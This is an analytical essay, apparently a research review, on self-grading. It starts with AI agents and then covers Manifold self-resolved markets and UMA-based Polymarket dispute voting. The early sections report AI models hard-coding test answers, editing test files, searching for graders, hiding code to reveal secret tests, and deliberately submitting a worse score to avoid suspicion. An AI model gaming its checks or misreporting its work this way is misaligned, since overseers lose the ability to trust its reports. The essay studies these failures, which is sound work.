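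Suppose the checkout page shows a total of 44 dollars when it should show 40. The agent might write a test that misses the error and sincerely report success. Or it might change an existing test to expect 44, decide that its job was only to stop the page from crashing, or claim to have run a test that it never ran. The page overcharges the customer in every case, but only the first is clearly an honest mistake. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs an independent test of the page, the original instructions and a record of what the agent did.

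Honest mistakes are likely to be common. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that models without outside feedback largely cannot correct their own reasoning, and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. An agent that revises its own work may therefore improve the style without finding the errors.

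Current systems also routinely write the expected test answers directly into their programs and downplay problems to score well, according to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for related behaviour, some from its own tests and some from a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model.

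| Behaviour | Model | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons openly about what the grader wants | Two versions of o3 from partway through training | 30–32% of transcripts |
| Takes a final action aimed at the grader | The same two versions | 39–42% of transcripts |
| Searches for the grader or reads its code | The same two versions | Up to a third of attempts |
| Shows internal signs of attention to a grader that it never mentions | Claude Opus 4.8 during training | About 5% of sampled attempts |

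These figures don't measure how often agents falsely report success. The o3 figures come from tests designed to bring out attention to the grader, so they probably overstate how often o3 attends to the grader in ordinary work. An agent may also read a test for an innocent reason, such as learning the required format.

Højmark and colleagues cite METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model obtaining the correct answers without permission, then submitting a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An audit for inflated grades alone would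 have missed this cheating because the model had lowered its own score.

Criteria can also become weaker without deliberate cheating. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that when a model writes and applies the criteria in a single step, it tailors them to what the agent did. If an agent books a flight for the wrong day, the Judge might check only whether it booked a suitable flight. The remedy is to write the criteria from the task alone, before the Judge sees the attempt. The Judge then scores the attempt twice, with and without the relevant screenshots, to expose claims that the screenshots do not support.

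An agent that plans its own work may also have good reasons to revise its criteria along the way. *SkillCoach* (2026) allows a revision under two conditions. The revision must not lower the score from a fixed check, which uses test results that the judge models cannot change, and it must clearly improve quality, including the evidence for the verdicts. This prevents the system from loosening standards that the fixed check measures, but protects other standards less.

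### Siding with the grader

A model that does what its grader rewards may just be doing what its user wants, because the two are usually the same. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, separated the two by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of false documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and its leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents in which the two were reversed. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

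In early trials, models that learned what one party wanted often assumed that the others wanted it too, so documents about the grader alone would not have been enough.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run with no safety training. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against leadership and against an invented European law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general. But the trend was clear on only two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

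They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

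The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so they do not account for the 87%. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which would lower both figures but would not explain why the gap between them was so much wider in the late version.

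Rewriting tests may encourage the same tendency. Redwood Research had rewarded two models whenever their code passed its tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the originals a choice of programming style unrelated to the cheating. The gap in favour of the grader was larger in the trained models than in the originals, rising from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

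If a model's honesty depends on what it thinks its grader rewards, a self-grading model's honesty depends on its own standards. Developers can change a separate grader's standards, and the 9% figure suggests that the model may respond if it learns of the change. When the model is also the Judge, training that changes its behaviour can change its standards too. This is an extrapolation, since none of these tests made o3 its own grader.

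The main finding also rests on one training run and mostly short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not produce the effect, or the documents may not have worked as well on that model. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times, and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

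A model can also be wrong about what its grader rewards. OpenAI describes models that recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. A self-grading model might make fewer such mistakes, since it can consult its own judgment. But if that judgment is poor, consulting it would only help the model exploit it.

### Varied training and habits that spread

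Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during such training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, including reward-seeking.

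For example, suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates, split equally among 10 kinds of task. Only 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works on just one kind. With 100 kinds of task, that number falls to 10. Working out what the grader rewards could help on every task, so all 1,000 updates can reinforce it, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to the others. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in an earlier toy model, that enough task variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

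In self-play, variety helps keep a Proposer from writing the same few tasks, but if the prediction is right, it may also favour a Solver that learns what its Judge rewards. The risk would be greatest when one Judge grades every kind of task, because a style it favours would raise the Solver's grades on all of them. Testing this would require runs that vary the range of tasks while keeping the Judge and the amount of training fixed.

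A habit can also spread without any reward of its own. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to predict how natural selection changes a trait. For a habit that each attempt either shows or doesn't, the expected change is proportional to

q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)

Here q is the share of attempts that show the habit, r₁ is their average reward, and r₀ is the average reward of the rest. Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts end with a confident claim of success, and their average reward is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the others. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, so the habit becomes more common. This happens even if the grader ignores the claim and the confident attempts just happen to contain better work. The agent may then make the same claim when its work is bad.

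*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* confirmed the basic pattern in a toy experiment. Traits that correlated with high reward became more common, even though the reward function did not include them, and traits that correlated with low reward became rarer.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to 318 training runs. It uses how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning, and how much advantage the reward gives it, to predict how the behaviour will change. Predicted and actual gains in reward correlated at 0.79, and the method also predicted how far changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. In its equation, reward rises faster when the scores within a group of attempts differ more. If a model graded its own attempts, reward would rise whether those differences came from better work or from more effective flattery.

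An increase in false success reports after self-graded training would therefore not prove that self-grading caused it. Training might have reinforced false reports that happened to accompany good work, or another part of the training might have produced them. To isolate the effect of self-grading, developers would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one rewarded by its own grades and the other by an outside check, as Africa and Ting did with small models. Developers' accounts of commercial systems rarely include such a comparison.

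## Forecast markets whose authors decide the outcome

On Manifold, a forecasting website that launched in early 2022, anyone can write a question, trade on the answer and then decide what the answer was. The site's trades are public and provide a kind of evidence about self-grading that AI developers rarely publish. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, retrieved the records of 194,347 markets that users created between 2021 and 2026.

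Users trade in mana, a play currency they can't convert into cash. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, each new user starts with 1,000 mana, and each correct share pays 1 mana. A program called an automated market maker always has shares for sale and raises the price as people buy, so an author doesn't have to find someone to bet against. Many markets attract little attention. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that more than half of the questions resolved in each month of late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters.

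Manifold also recommends self-markets as a way to stay motivated. The author bets YES on reaching a goal and lets other people bet NO, so that finishing earns a payout.

### What a false YES is worth

Suppose the person who created the thesis market described earlier holds 1,000 YES shares, bought for 400 mana, and the thesis isn't finished on Friday. They would lose the 400 mana by honestly resolving the market NO, but would receive 1,000 mana, a profit of 600, by falsely resolving it YES.

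The author is therefore 1,000 mana better off by lying, or 1 mana per share. The purchase price doesn't affect this difference, because the author has already spent the money. An author who had paid 0.90 mana per share would make 100 mana from a false YES and lose 900 from an honest NO.

Now suppose that moderators change a false YES to NO with probability q, and charge the author a penalty of F mana when they do. On average, a false YES earns

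(1 − q) × 600 − q × (400 + F) = 600 − q(1,000 + F)

An honest NO earns −400, so honesty pays better when

q > 1,000/(1,000 + F)

If moderators cancel the market instead, everyone gets their stake back, including the 400 mana the author would have lost by being honest. The condition then becomes q > 1,000/(600 + F), which is harder to meet.

| Penalty (mana) | Chance of action needed if moderators change YES to NO | Chance of action needed if moderators cancel the market |
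|---|---|---|
| 0 | Honesty never pays better | Honesty never pays better |
| 250 | 80% | Honesty never pays better |
| 1,000 | 50% | 63% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 22% |
| 9,000 | 10% | 10% |

If moderators catch one false resolution in five, the penalty has to be about four times the amount at stake. That penalty is four times what a new user starts with, and a user who abandons the account never pays it.

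Reputation can also deter lying. If traders notice the lie and avoid the author's later markets, the author loses R mana of future income whether or not a moderator acts. The condition becomes q > (1,000 − R)/(1,000 + F), so once R exceeds 1,000, the author does better by being honest even without moderators. Manifold once paid authors 5 mana for each of a market's first 50 traders, up to 250 mana per market. Losing the full bonus on four markets would cancel the 1,000 mana gained from the lie. Reputation would not deter an author who never meant to write another market, or whose lie nobody could detect.

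Many people would also resolve their markets honestly because they dislike cheating or want to know how good the forecast was. The calculation shows only how much honest resolution depends on such motives under these rules.

### How the rules changed

Manifold at first left almost everything to the author of each market. The *Community FAQ*, which a user compiled around mid-2022, begins its answer to what happens if an author resolves a market incorrectly or not at all with the word "Nothing." Manifold's staff could already overturn resolutions, but did so only in extreme cases. The FAQ advises traders to check an author's past resolutions and to avoid markets by people they don't trust. It allows authors to bet in their own markets, but warns that some behaviour will look "shady", such as putting everything on the correct answer just before the market closes.

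A later version of Manifold's *FAQ* allowed intervention in exceptional circumstances but still described resolution as irreversible. Authors could also resolve a market as N/A, which cancels it and returns the stakes. Manifold had good reasons to allow this, such as criteria that turned out to be unworkable, and tried not to punish authors for it.

However, an author who trades can profit from the power to cancel. Suppose the author thinks a goal has a 40% chance of success and buys 1,000 YES shares at 0.40 mana each. If the author resolves the market honestly, the expected profit is zero. If the author cancels whenever the goal fails, they make 600 mana in 40% of cases and lose nothing in the rest, for an expected profit of 240 mana. Cancelling doesn't require the author to make a false statement about what happened.

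*Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), a forecasting column, describes Manifold's plan to combine play-money points with cash prizes through a "sweepstakes" model. As it prepared to bring in real money, Manifold announced in May 2024 that it would significantly tighten its resolution rules to eliminate abuse, and that market authors would normally lose the power to cancel markets. Manifold said it was concerned about traders who sold at a profit and spent the proceeds before a cancellation took the profit back.

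Some authors objected because they had written questions of the form "If X happens, will Y happen?" and had promised to cancel them if X didn't happen. Manifold suggested listing the four combinations of X and Y as separate answers instead.

In March 2025, Manifold told its investors that it had shut down the sweepstakes and returned to play money, but it kept the limit on cancelling markets. Under the current FAQ, only moderators and staff can cancel a market. Authors may still trade in their own markets and resolve them using their own judgment. Moderators overturn resolutions in exceptional circumstances and may resolve a market again after abuse or a misresolution. Traders can also review authors. In most markets, the author's resolution is therefore still the only one.

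### What moderators correct

Manifold gives its moderators more detailed instructions, meant to balance correct results against authors' sense of ownership. The instructions are undated but consistent with the current FAQ.

| Situation | What moderators do |
|---|---|
| Everyone agrees that the resolution contradicts the criteria | Correct it and warn the author |
| The resolution is defensible, even if only poorly | Comment if they wish, but leave it alone |
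| The author resolved early, in a way that is at least 90% likely to be right | Ask the author to reopen the market, and leave it alone if the author refuses |
| The author gains a lot from an ambiguous resolution for the first time | Give a warning and the benefit of the doubt, unless fraud is very obvious |
| The author commits fraud or repeats the offence | Correct the resolution if there is a correct one, otherwise cancel the market, and report the author for a possible fine or ban |

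Manifold's *Mod Powers* describes bans that stop a user from trading, or from creating and resolving markets, and tells moderators to treat repeat offenders more harshly.

These rules work best when the criteria are clear and other people can see what happened. If the thesis author had promised to post the finished document by Friday and posted nothing, everyone could agree that YES was wrong. If the criterion is only that the author will "finish", a rough draft might count, so the author would probably keep the 600 mana and receive a warning at most. Even after proven fraud, moderators cancel an ambiguous market that has no correct answer, and the author gets the 400 mana back unless an administrator imposes a fine.

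An author can therefore raise the expected return on a false resolution by wording the question vaguely. A Proposer in self-play has a similar opportunity when ambiguous tasks earn it more reward.

Only the author can check the answer to some questions, such as "Will I eat pizza tonight?" Manifold allows these markets but normally excludes them from its leagues, which rank traders competitively. It makes an exception if the author does not trade, gives friends no inside advantage and states in advance what concrete evidence will settle the question. These conditions remove the author's direct financial stake and give other people something to check. But an author who ignores the leagues has no reason to meet the conditions.

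### The case for letting authors decide

In the post that launched Manifold, James Grugett, one of its three founders, acknowledged that an author could be dishonest and that traders might have no recourse. His main argument for letting authors resolve their own questions was that it makes new questions possible. Sites that require objective criteria can't host "Will I enjoy moving to Miami?", although the answer may matter more to the person asking than most news does. He also argued that putting one person in charge makes resolution much simpler, even for objective questions.

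Grugett later recalled that nearly everyone who heard the idea thought it was crazy, including partners at the start-up investor Y Combinator. He concluded that "this system largely works" even though some authors make mistakes or act in bad faith. In his view, traders who disagree with an author's resolution can stop betting in that author's markets.

This remedy works only for people who learn that something went wrong, and they learn it after losing their mana. It also works better for authors with a long record than for new ones. Grugett is well placed to judge how often users complain, but he gives no figures, and he helped build the system he defends.

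The 2022 post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues, by contrast, that when the criteria are unclear, traders profit by predicting how the question's author will rule, so the price reflects the author's views instead of the event. For a question about whether Russia would use chemical weapons in Ukraine, the post argues that a serious investor would research how sympathetic the author had been to each side. This criticism applies even when the author is honest, because traders still need to guess the author's opinions.

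The post's main example is a market about LessWrong, an online forum that marks an annual event by letting certain users press a button that takes down its front page. Traders bet on how much of the day would pass before someone pressed it. A bug let an unauthorised user press the button early, and the page went down. A trader who saw this could reasonably have bet on an early time. But the market stayed open, apparently because an accidental takedown didn't count, and the price moved against that bet. The author eventually cancelled the market, which returned everyone's mana.

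One commenter on the post pointed out that precise criteria can fail too. Kalshi, a regulated real-money exchange, ran a market on whether the US government would forgive student loans. The market's detailed rules required an executive order or a law. The government announced debt relief by another route, so traders who had correctly predicted forgiveness lost money. A Manifold engineer in the discussion largely agreed with the critics. He thought subjective resolution suits bets among friends but not questions with a wider audience, and suggested a reputation system or letting authors hand the decision to someone more objective.

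### Bonds as a substitute for reputation

Reputation doesn't help an honest author whom nobody knows yet. A Manifold user therefore proposed resolution bonds. An author would deposit mana when opening a market and lose it if they resolved the market badly. New authors could post large bonds at first and rely on their record later.

In the calculation above, a bond adds to the penalty F, and the site can collect it even if the author leaves. But someone has to decide when a resolution is bad, and that person can make mistakes. Suppose the judge takes the bond after a false resolution with probability q and after an honest one with probability e. If B is the size of the bond and there is no other penalty, honesty pays better when

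(q − e) × B > (1 − q) × 1,000

This ignores any effect of a wrong ruling on the payout. With q = 0.2 and e = 0, the bond must exceed 4,000 mana. If the judge also punishes 5% of honest authors (e = 0.05), the bond must exceed about 5,300 mana. If honest and dishonest authors are equally likely to lose the bond, no bond is large enough.

The proposal offers three possible judges. The market's traders could vote, but a majority that had bet on the wrong answer could outvote an honest author. The author could name a judge in advance. Or a second market could be used to decide whether the first was resolved fairly, though it would also need a trustworthy resolution. Manifold's team had discussed similar ideas, but Grugett considered many of them convoluted or unnecessary. Another user preferred to keep the system simple and admit where it relies on trust. The current FAQ does not mention bonds.

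### When an author looks dishonest

Suspicion of a market's author can affect its price. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, an account from Manifold's team, describes a market that a new user opened on 20 May 2023. Users could bet on whether another well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders knew of no such plan and quickly pushed the price from 50% to 10%.

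The next day, the author began buying YES shares in increasing amounts. Because this was the author's first market, some traders feared that the author planned to collect YES shares and then resolve the market YES regardless of what happened. Manifold's team promised to correct any wrong resolution, so that traders could bet on the event itself without having to factor in the risk of fraud.

Such a promise can change the price a great deal. Suppose a trader gives the event a 10% chance, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the author will falsely resolve YES if it doesn't happen. A YES share is then worth 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37 mana. If the trader is sure that moderators would correct a false resolution, the share is worth only 0.10 mana. At a price of 25%, the trader would buy in the first case and sell in the second, even though their belief about the event is the same.

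The author turned out to have inside information. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was about to publish a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by the heads of leading AI companies. It asked the author to delete the market because a leak could have weakened the statement's effect. The author sold the YES shares, and Manifold declined to delete the market.

Other insiders kept buying, and a few agreed not to push the price above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply. The site's top trader was 95% sure that someone had inside information but was unsure of the date, and lost a sizable amount on NO shares. The statement appeared on 30 May, so YES was the correct resolution.

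Traders could see that an author with no track record was buying heavily on one side. This was equally consistent with planned fraud and inside knowledge, and traders could tell which it was only once the event happened. Most self-markets have no public event that would settle the question.

### What 6,150 self-markets show

Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied 6,150 self-markets created by 1,660 people. Each had a YES or NO resolution and at least one purchase by someone other than its author. The market authors resolved 45.0% of them YES, while the final prices averaged 49.4%. Prices overstated success by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points in markets about outside events. Among self-markets with final prices between 20% and 80%, the overstatement was 9.4 points.

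These figures rule out the crudest kind of cheating. Authors reported NO more often than YES, and they reported YES less often than traders expected. They cancelled self-markets only slightly more often than users cancelled markets about outside events (5.0% against 4.6%), although for part of this period they could have cancelled the ones they were losing.

But the study compares prices with the authors' verdicts, not with what happened. Suppose people reach 40% of their goals and falsely claim success on a tenth of the rest. Authors would then resolve 46% of the markets YES. If traders expected this, prices would average 46% and the market would look well calibrated, even though about one in eight YES resolutions was false. If traders expected more fraud than there was, prices would average more than the share of markets resolved YES, as they do in the real data.

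Chen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that traders too readily believe other people will achieve their goals. During the first day of trading, traders moved the prices of outside events 4.5 points towards NO on average, closer to the rate at which such events happen. They moved the prices of people's goals only 0.8 points towards NO, although authors reported success on only 44% of those goals.

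The overstatement also appeared in markets where the author never traded. An author without shares gains no mana from a false YES, so expected fraud is a less convincing explanation there. Traders may still have expected fraud, because they could not know that the author would stay out of the market, and some authors may want to look successful.

### Knowledge, control and the power to resolve

The study also found that authors' purchases in self-markets ended up on the winning side 4.0 points more often than strangers' purchases in the same market. In markets about outside events, authors did no better than strangers. Authors made 62% of their self-market purchases, measured in mana, in the final day before the close. On earlier purchases, their advantage was only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

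An author might buy YES on Friday afternoon, shortly before resolving the thesis market YES. The author may have just submitted the thesis and be trading on that knowledge, or may have bought the shares and then worked all evening to earn the payout, which is the motivating effect that Manifold recommends. The thesis may also still be unfinished when the market resolves. The trading record is the same in all three cases because the author's resolution determines which side wins.

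The 4.0-point advantage is compatible with a wide range of fraud rates. As a rough calculation, suppose authors otherwise choose no better than strangers, and strangers divide their purchases evenly between YES and NO. Authors would then gain the whole advantage by flipping the result in their own favour in 4% of markets. Better knowledge could produce the same advantage without any false resolutions. The fraud rate could also be higher than 4%, because authors who are too optimistic about themselves might do worse than strangers if they resolved every market honestly.

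Other results are suggestive but have the same weakness. On average, self-markets overstated success by 3.5 points more than markets about outside events did, and by 5.7 points more where the author never traded. Authors who hold YES shares might resolve failures as successes, which would bring the YES rate closer to the price. They might also work harder because of the bet, or reveal useful information through their trades.

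The authors' profits are some evidence against widespread fraud. An author who plans to falsely resolve a market YES can buy shares before the price reflects the plan, and should earn more per share than other traders. Authors earned 0.7 points less per share than strangers who bought in the same market on the same day. But the margin of error is about 3.3 points in either direction, and strangers who happened to buy on a cheating author's side would also have profited.

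### No measured rate of misresolution

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often authors on Manifold misresolve their markets. Chen and colleagues leave disputes and moderators' corrections to future research. Even a full count of corrections would miss false resolutions that nobody reported, or that moderators considered defensible.

The nearest figure is a Manifold insider's rough guess that about 1 in 20 large markets had problems with their criteria, and that many of these were cancelled. The guess is about flawed questions, which even honest authors can write. It doesn't measure how often authors resolve markets wrongly, which a dishonest author can do even when the question is clear. It also covers large markets, which have more people watching than a typical self-market.

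Dispute rates from other platforms don't fill the gap either. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) counts disputes in 0.31% of 529,408 markets, but losing traders may dispute a correct resolution or leave a wrong one unchallenged.

More calibration data would not help either. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 post, includes 1,719 markets tagged as personal goals, of which 45.6% resolved YES. This is close to the rate in the study by Chen and colleagues, but both rates depend on market authors resolving their own markets. The post's author decided to withdraw it after a reader pointed out that it selected markets using information unavailable at the time of the forecasts.

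### A study that could measure it

A better study would recruit people before they open their self-markets and have them state what evidence will settle each question. For a question about submitting a thesis, this might be the university's confirmation that it was submitted. The evidence has to be agreed in advance because it is hard to judge afterwards what outsiders could have checked. Two research assistants working with Chen and colleagues tried to tell from the questions whether other people could verify the outcome, and they agreed on only 55% of the questions.

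Two reviewers would then decide each outcome from the question and the evidence, without seeing the author's resolution or which shares the author held. They could answer "unclear", so that vague questions would not count as misresolutions. The main results would be how often the author's resolution contradicted the reviewers' decision and whether the contradictions favoured the author's shares. Honest mistakes should help and hurt authors about equally, whereas fraud should mostly help them.

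Randomly assigning authors to two groups would further separate the three explanations. The first group would trade in and resolve their own markets, as authors do now. The second group would also trade in their own markets, but an outsider would resolve them. Both groups would have the same knowledge and the same control over their work, so if the second group's purchases won less often, the power to resolve would be the likely reason. The study would also have to compare how often people actually reached their goals, because authors who can't award themselves a YES may work harder.

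A third group, whose authors resolve their markets but may not trade, would show how often people misreport success when they have no mana at stake. The researchers could also measure how much fraud traders expect by telling them who will resolve each market. If people in the first two groups reached their goals equally often, higher prices where authors resolved would suggest that traders were allowing for false YES resolutions.

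The study would need to be large, because misresolution may be rare. If the true rate is 2%, researchers would need to check about 3,000 markets to estimate it to within half a percentage point. If they check only 300 and find no misresolutions, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

Software could reduce the cost of review but could not yet replace the reviewers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that its automated system resolves 4.9% of questions wrongly, based on a human check of 100 questions. If authors misresolved 1% of their markets, about five out of six disagreements between them and such a system would be the system's mistakes. The system could still flag markets for people to examine, if they also checked a random sample of the rest.

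Even this study could not cover "Will I enjoy moving to Miami?", because nobody but the author knows the answer.

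## Forecast markets settled by someone other than the author

If someone else resolved the thesis market, its author could no longer profit from an unfinished draft just by declaring success. But a false YES resolution would still pay anyone holding YES shares just as much, and the resolver might be one of them. The resolver would also have to apply whatever criteria the author had written.

Polymarket, a large forecasting site where people trade with real money, uses a separate system called UMA to settle most of its markets. People who own UMA's tradable digital token can vote on disputed outcomes, and their votes count in proportion to the number of tokens they have staked (deposited as security).

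### From a proposal to a vote

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the deposits and the voting threshold. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives the time limits.

| Step | What happens | Who can lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A participant proposes an outcome and deposits a bond, typically 750 dollars | The proposer, if a challenge succeeds |
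| Objection window | For a period of two hours to two days, anyone can challenge the proposal by depositing an equal bond. If nobody does, it becomes final | The challenger, if the vote supports the proposal |
| Vote | UMA token holders vote in secret and then reveal their votes, which takes two to four days. An outcome needs 65% to pass | Voters who back a losing answer or fail to vote |
| Payout | The market pays the holders of winning shares | Traders on the losing side, even if the vote was wrong |

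A challenge does not always lead straight to a vote. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) gives a typical record of a disputed market, in which a second proposal follows the dispute and the market then resolves.

The procedure is cheap because most proposals go unchallenged, but it relies on someone noticing a false proposal and having enough at stake to object. Suppose a false YES would wipe out a trader's 1,000 NO shares. A successful challenge saves the trader $1,000, and a failed one costs the $750 bond. Ignoring any reward for winning, a challenge is worthwhile if the trader sees more than a 43% chance of success. A trader with only 100 shares would need more than an 88% chance, so false proposals in small markets may go through even when traders notice them.

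### How often people object

Disputes are rare. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* found at least one challenge in 1,634 Polymarket markets, the 0.31% mentioned earlier. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,334 disputes against about 2.1 million proposals up to September 2026, or 0.2%. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed events among 140,582 in October 2025, or 0.4%. Kota gives a higher figure of about 1.5% for UMA as a whole.

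Disputed markets also tend to be large. They accounted for 8.6% of the trading volume in the markets whose dispute records were available.

The dispute rate depended heavily on where the answer was supposed to come from.

| Source named in the market | Markets | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
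| The market's own description only | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

In general, people rarely dispute numbers they can look up and more often dispute answers that someone has to interpret. The dispute rate was 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word, though this figure rests on only 18 disputes.

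The same study compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules went with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with a clause for unusual cases, such as a postponed match, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among these markets, however, those whose clauses covered more cases had fewer disputes. The likely explanation is that authors add these clauses when they expect trouble, and that thorough clauses then help. These are correlations, so rewriting a market's rules might not change its risk by the same amount.

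Wen and colleagues concluded instead that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports, not from unclear rules. They gave four language models the rules of 1,098 events, half of them disputed, and asked which would lead to disputes. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models were given only 12 examples. A statistical model trained on the larger dataset ranked a disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time. Information available at launch therefore does help predict disputes, although some of it is the topic rather than the wording. But checking the 5% of markets that the model ranked riskiest would have found only 27% of the disputes.

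### Why a dispute rate is not an error rate

A dispute may be about timing. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 past UMA votes and found that 54% ended in the verdict "too early". This means the voters decided that the answer had been proposed before the rules allowed one, even if it might later prove right.

Errors can also pass without any dispute, so the number of disputes does not show how many errors went unchallenged. Suppose that 1% of a million proposals are wrong, and that traders challenge a fifth of the wrong ones and one in a thousand of the correct ones. There will be about 3,000 disputes, and 8,000 wrong proposals will become final. If only 0.2% are wrong, there will again be about 3,000 disputes even though traders challenge every wrong proposal, along with one in a thousand of the correct ones.

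None of these studies checked a random sample of undisputed markets against outside evidence, which would be necessary to tell these cases apart. The dispute rate is even weaker evidence of whether the votes are correct, since a vote can replace a correct proposal with a false one or confirm a false one.

### When voters have something to gain

In March 2025, Polymarket ran a market, with about 7 million dollars in trading volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. According to Liu and colleagues, public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement yet existed. Someone nevertheless proposed YES, and someone else challenged it, but the vote failed to correct the error and the market settled as YES.

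Voters who also trade can profit from such a result. Once an outcome is clear, shares on the losing side cost almost nothing. An attacker who found enough sellers could buy a million of them at 2 cents each, for 20,000 dollars, and receive a million dollars if the vote declared that side the winner.

UMA has no independent check on the vote. The winning answer counts as the correct one, so voters who push through a false result keep their stake, while those who voted honestly pay the penalty. The attackers' main risk is that a scandal lowers the price of their tokens. *SoK*, a survey of these markets (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), points out that a lower price would also make the next attack cheaper.

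A voter with no shares may have a reason to vote for a false answer. Suppose a voter knows that NO is correct but sees a 70% chance that YES will win. If matching the result earns $1 and missing it loses $1, voting YES earns 40 cents on average and voting NO loses 40 cents. The truth affects this voter's payout only through how others vote. The system usually works because the truth is the most obvious answer for everyone to agree on, but it can fail when a few large holders appear to favour another answer. Rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers has a similar weakness, since that reward also depends on agreement.

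When Rahman and colleagues wrote their survey, five wallets (accounts that hold tokens) controlled 45.6% of the votes in UMA, and the top 13 controlled more than the 65% required to pass a result. If everyone voted, those 13 together could pass any result, and the top five could block any result because the other voters would have less than 65%. One person can own several wallets, so the real concentration may be higher.

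Rahman and colleagues treat the minerals market as an example of voters following large holders. But neither they nor Liu and colleagues show what the voters had traded, so the case is strong evidence that a vote can go wrong but weaker evidence about why. A secret ballot prevents voters from copying one another directly, but a large holder can still announce a position before the vote.

### Making a corrupt majority pay

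Liu and colleagues propose a second check after the vote. For each disputed market, their system estimates the most anyone could gain from a false result, based on the money held in the market. The vote goes ahead only if voters commit enough stake. If controlling the vote takes 65% of that stake, a market with a possible gain of 650,000 dollars needs a total stake of one million dollars. Attackers would then have to risk at least as much as they could win. When voters use the same tokens to back several markets, the system also checks that it has not counted those tokens twice.

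Traders receive their money as soon as the vote is settled, but the voters' stake stays locked (for 48 hours in the researchers' simulations). During that time, anyone can deposit a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, the original payout stands, but the voters who supported the wrong outcome lose stake, which the system uses to compensate the traders who were harmed.

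The researchers applied these rules to 3,029 past disputed markets. In 24 of them, the possible gain exceeded the value of 65% of all staked UMA tokens. This estimate assumes that an attacker could capture all the money in a market, which would be difficult. But it also assumes that attackers would lose their stake, whereas under UMA's actual rules they would keep it.

The scheme looks affordable. If checking the evidence costs a voter 1 dollar on average, 99% of the markets with enough stake would need at most about 120 dollars in rewards, or about 480 dollars if checking costs 4 dollars. The rewards are low partly because one or a few large voters can often provide all the stake a market needs. Voting power would then be even more concentrated than in UMA's votes, and the vote would be safe only if the reviewer reliably punished false votes.

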